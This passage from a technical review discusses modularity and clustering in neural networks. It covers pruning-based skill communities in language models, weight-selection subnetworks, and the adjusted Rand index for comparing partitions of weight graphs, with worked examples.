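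Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, linked parts of Llama-type language models to skills by measuring how pruning affected performance on different datasets. The communities of skills did not match human categories of cognitive function, such as memory or social cognition. Fine-tuning the parts associated with a skill gave no clear gain over fine-tuning randomly chosen parts. But each community of parts had its own mix of skills, so the communities may reflect real structure even though they don't match the human categories.

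Starting from known subtasks gives more positive results. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that earlier inspection methods fail to link modules to their functions. They instead learn masks that select weights. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained MLPs on five calculations at once, such as a + b and a². They silenced weights one at a time to see which calculations each affected. For each calculation, they then kept roughly the quarter of the weights with the largest effect, or fewer in sparse networks. In networks trained with L₁ regularisation, these subnetworks did their own calculation almost as well as the full network but did worse on the others.

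Specialisation also varied with depth. On a scale where higher values mean that a weight's effects are concentrated on fewer calculations, the deepest hidden-layer matrix reached 0.88 under fairly strong regularisation, compared with 0.28 without any. The first matrix remained weakly specialised. Rossigneux and Haroun likewise found that competing blocks worked best in later layers, where they tended to group related classes such as dogs or vehicles. A test that averages over all layers could miss specialisation that exists only near the output.

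These results make the objection about granularity plausible, but they don't show that normalised cut can find separate functions. Shi and colleagues select weights, so two subnetworks can use the same neuron through different connections, and they need to know the calculations in advance. They got compact subnetworks with L₁ regularisation, but Filan and colleagues found that MLPs trained with it had a much higher n-cut than their shuffled copies. The tasks were different, but a network can evidently have separable functions in its weights without neurons that a cut would separate. Running spectral clustering on the five-calculation networks would test this directly, since the right answer is roughly known.

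### Agreement between partitions

Two ways of converting weights into a graph can score similarly on importance or coherence and still produce different clusters. Their partitions could each contain many important groups and have no group in common. Checking whether the clusters match requires comparing the cluster assignments themselves.

The adjusted Rand index does this. The Rand index is the share of pairs of nodes that two partitions treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. The adjusted version corrects for chance:

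$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\text{Rand index}-\text{expected Rand index}}{1-\text{expected Rand index}}.$$

The score is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Brain researchers also use it. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare communities in brain connectivity with a standard map of seven functional networks.

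In the earlier example with four hidden neurons, direct links paired h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, while shared connections paired h₁ with h₃ and h₂ with h₄. The two partitions agree on only two of the six pairs of neurons, so their Rand index is 0.33. Random pairings would average 0.56, which makes the adjusted index −0.5, worse than chance. In the seven-neuron rescaling example, changing *c* from 2 to 1/2 moves only h to the other cluster. The adjusted index between the two partitions is 0.42, even though the network still computes the same function.

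No published study seems to have compared the partitions that different weight conversions produce for the same trained network, with this index or any other. Wang's check on the attention-head communities in GPT-2 compared only random seeds of a single method.

The closest thing to such a study is a comparison by Lange and colleagues, which used eight measures of similarity between neurons, none of them a weight-graph conversion. They scored agreement by element similarity, which is high when one partition predicts the other well. Besides the split between upstream and downstream measures, they found that agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training, while much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks. Agreement between methods therefore doesn't always reflect something the network learned.

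Layers create the same problem for weight graphs. If two conversions both divide the network into the same layers, their partitions have an adjusted Rand index of 1 whatever the network has learned, because the index corrects for random labels but not for the network's architecture. A fair test would compute the index within each layer, or compare it with the agreement between the same two conversions on shuffled copies of the network. A simpler check would be to randomly rescale a trained ReLU network many times, cluster each version, and measure how far the index falls below its value for repeated k-means runs on the original.
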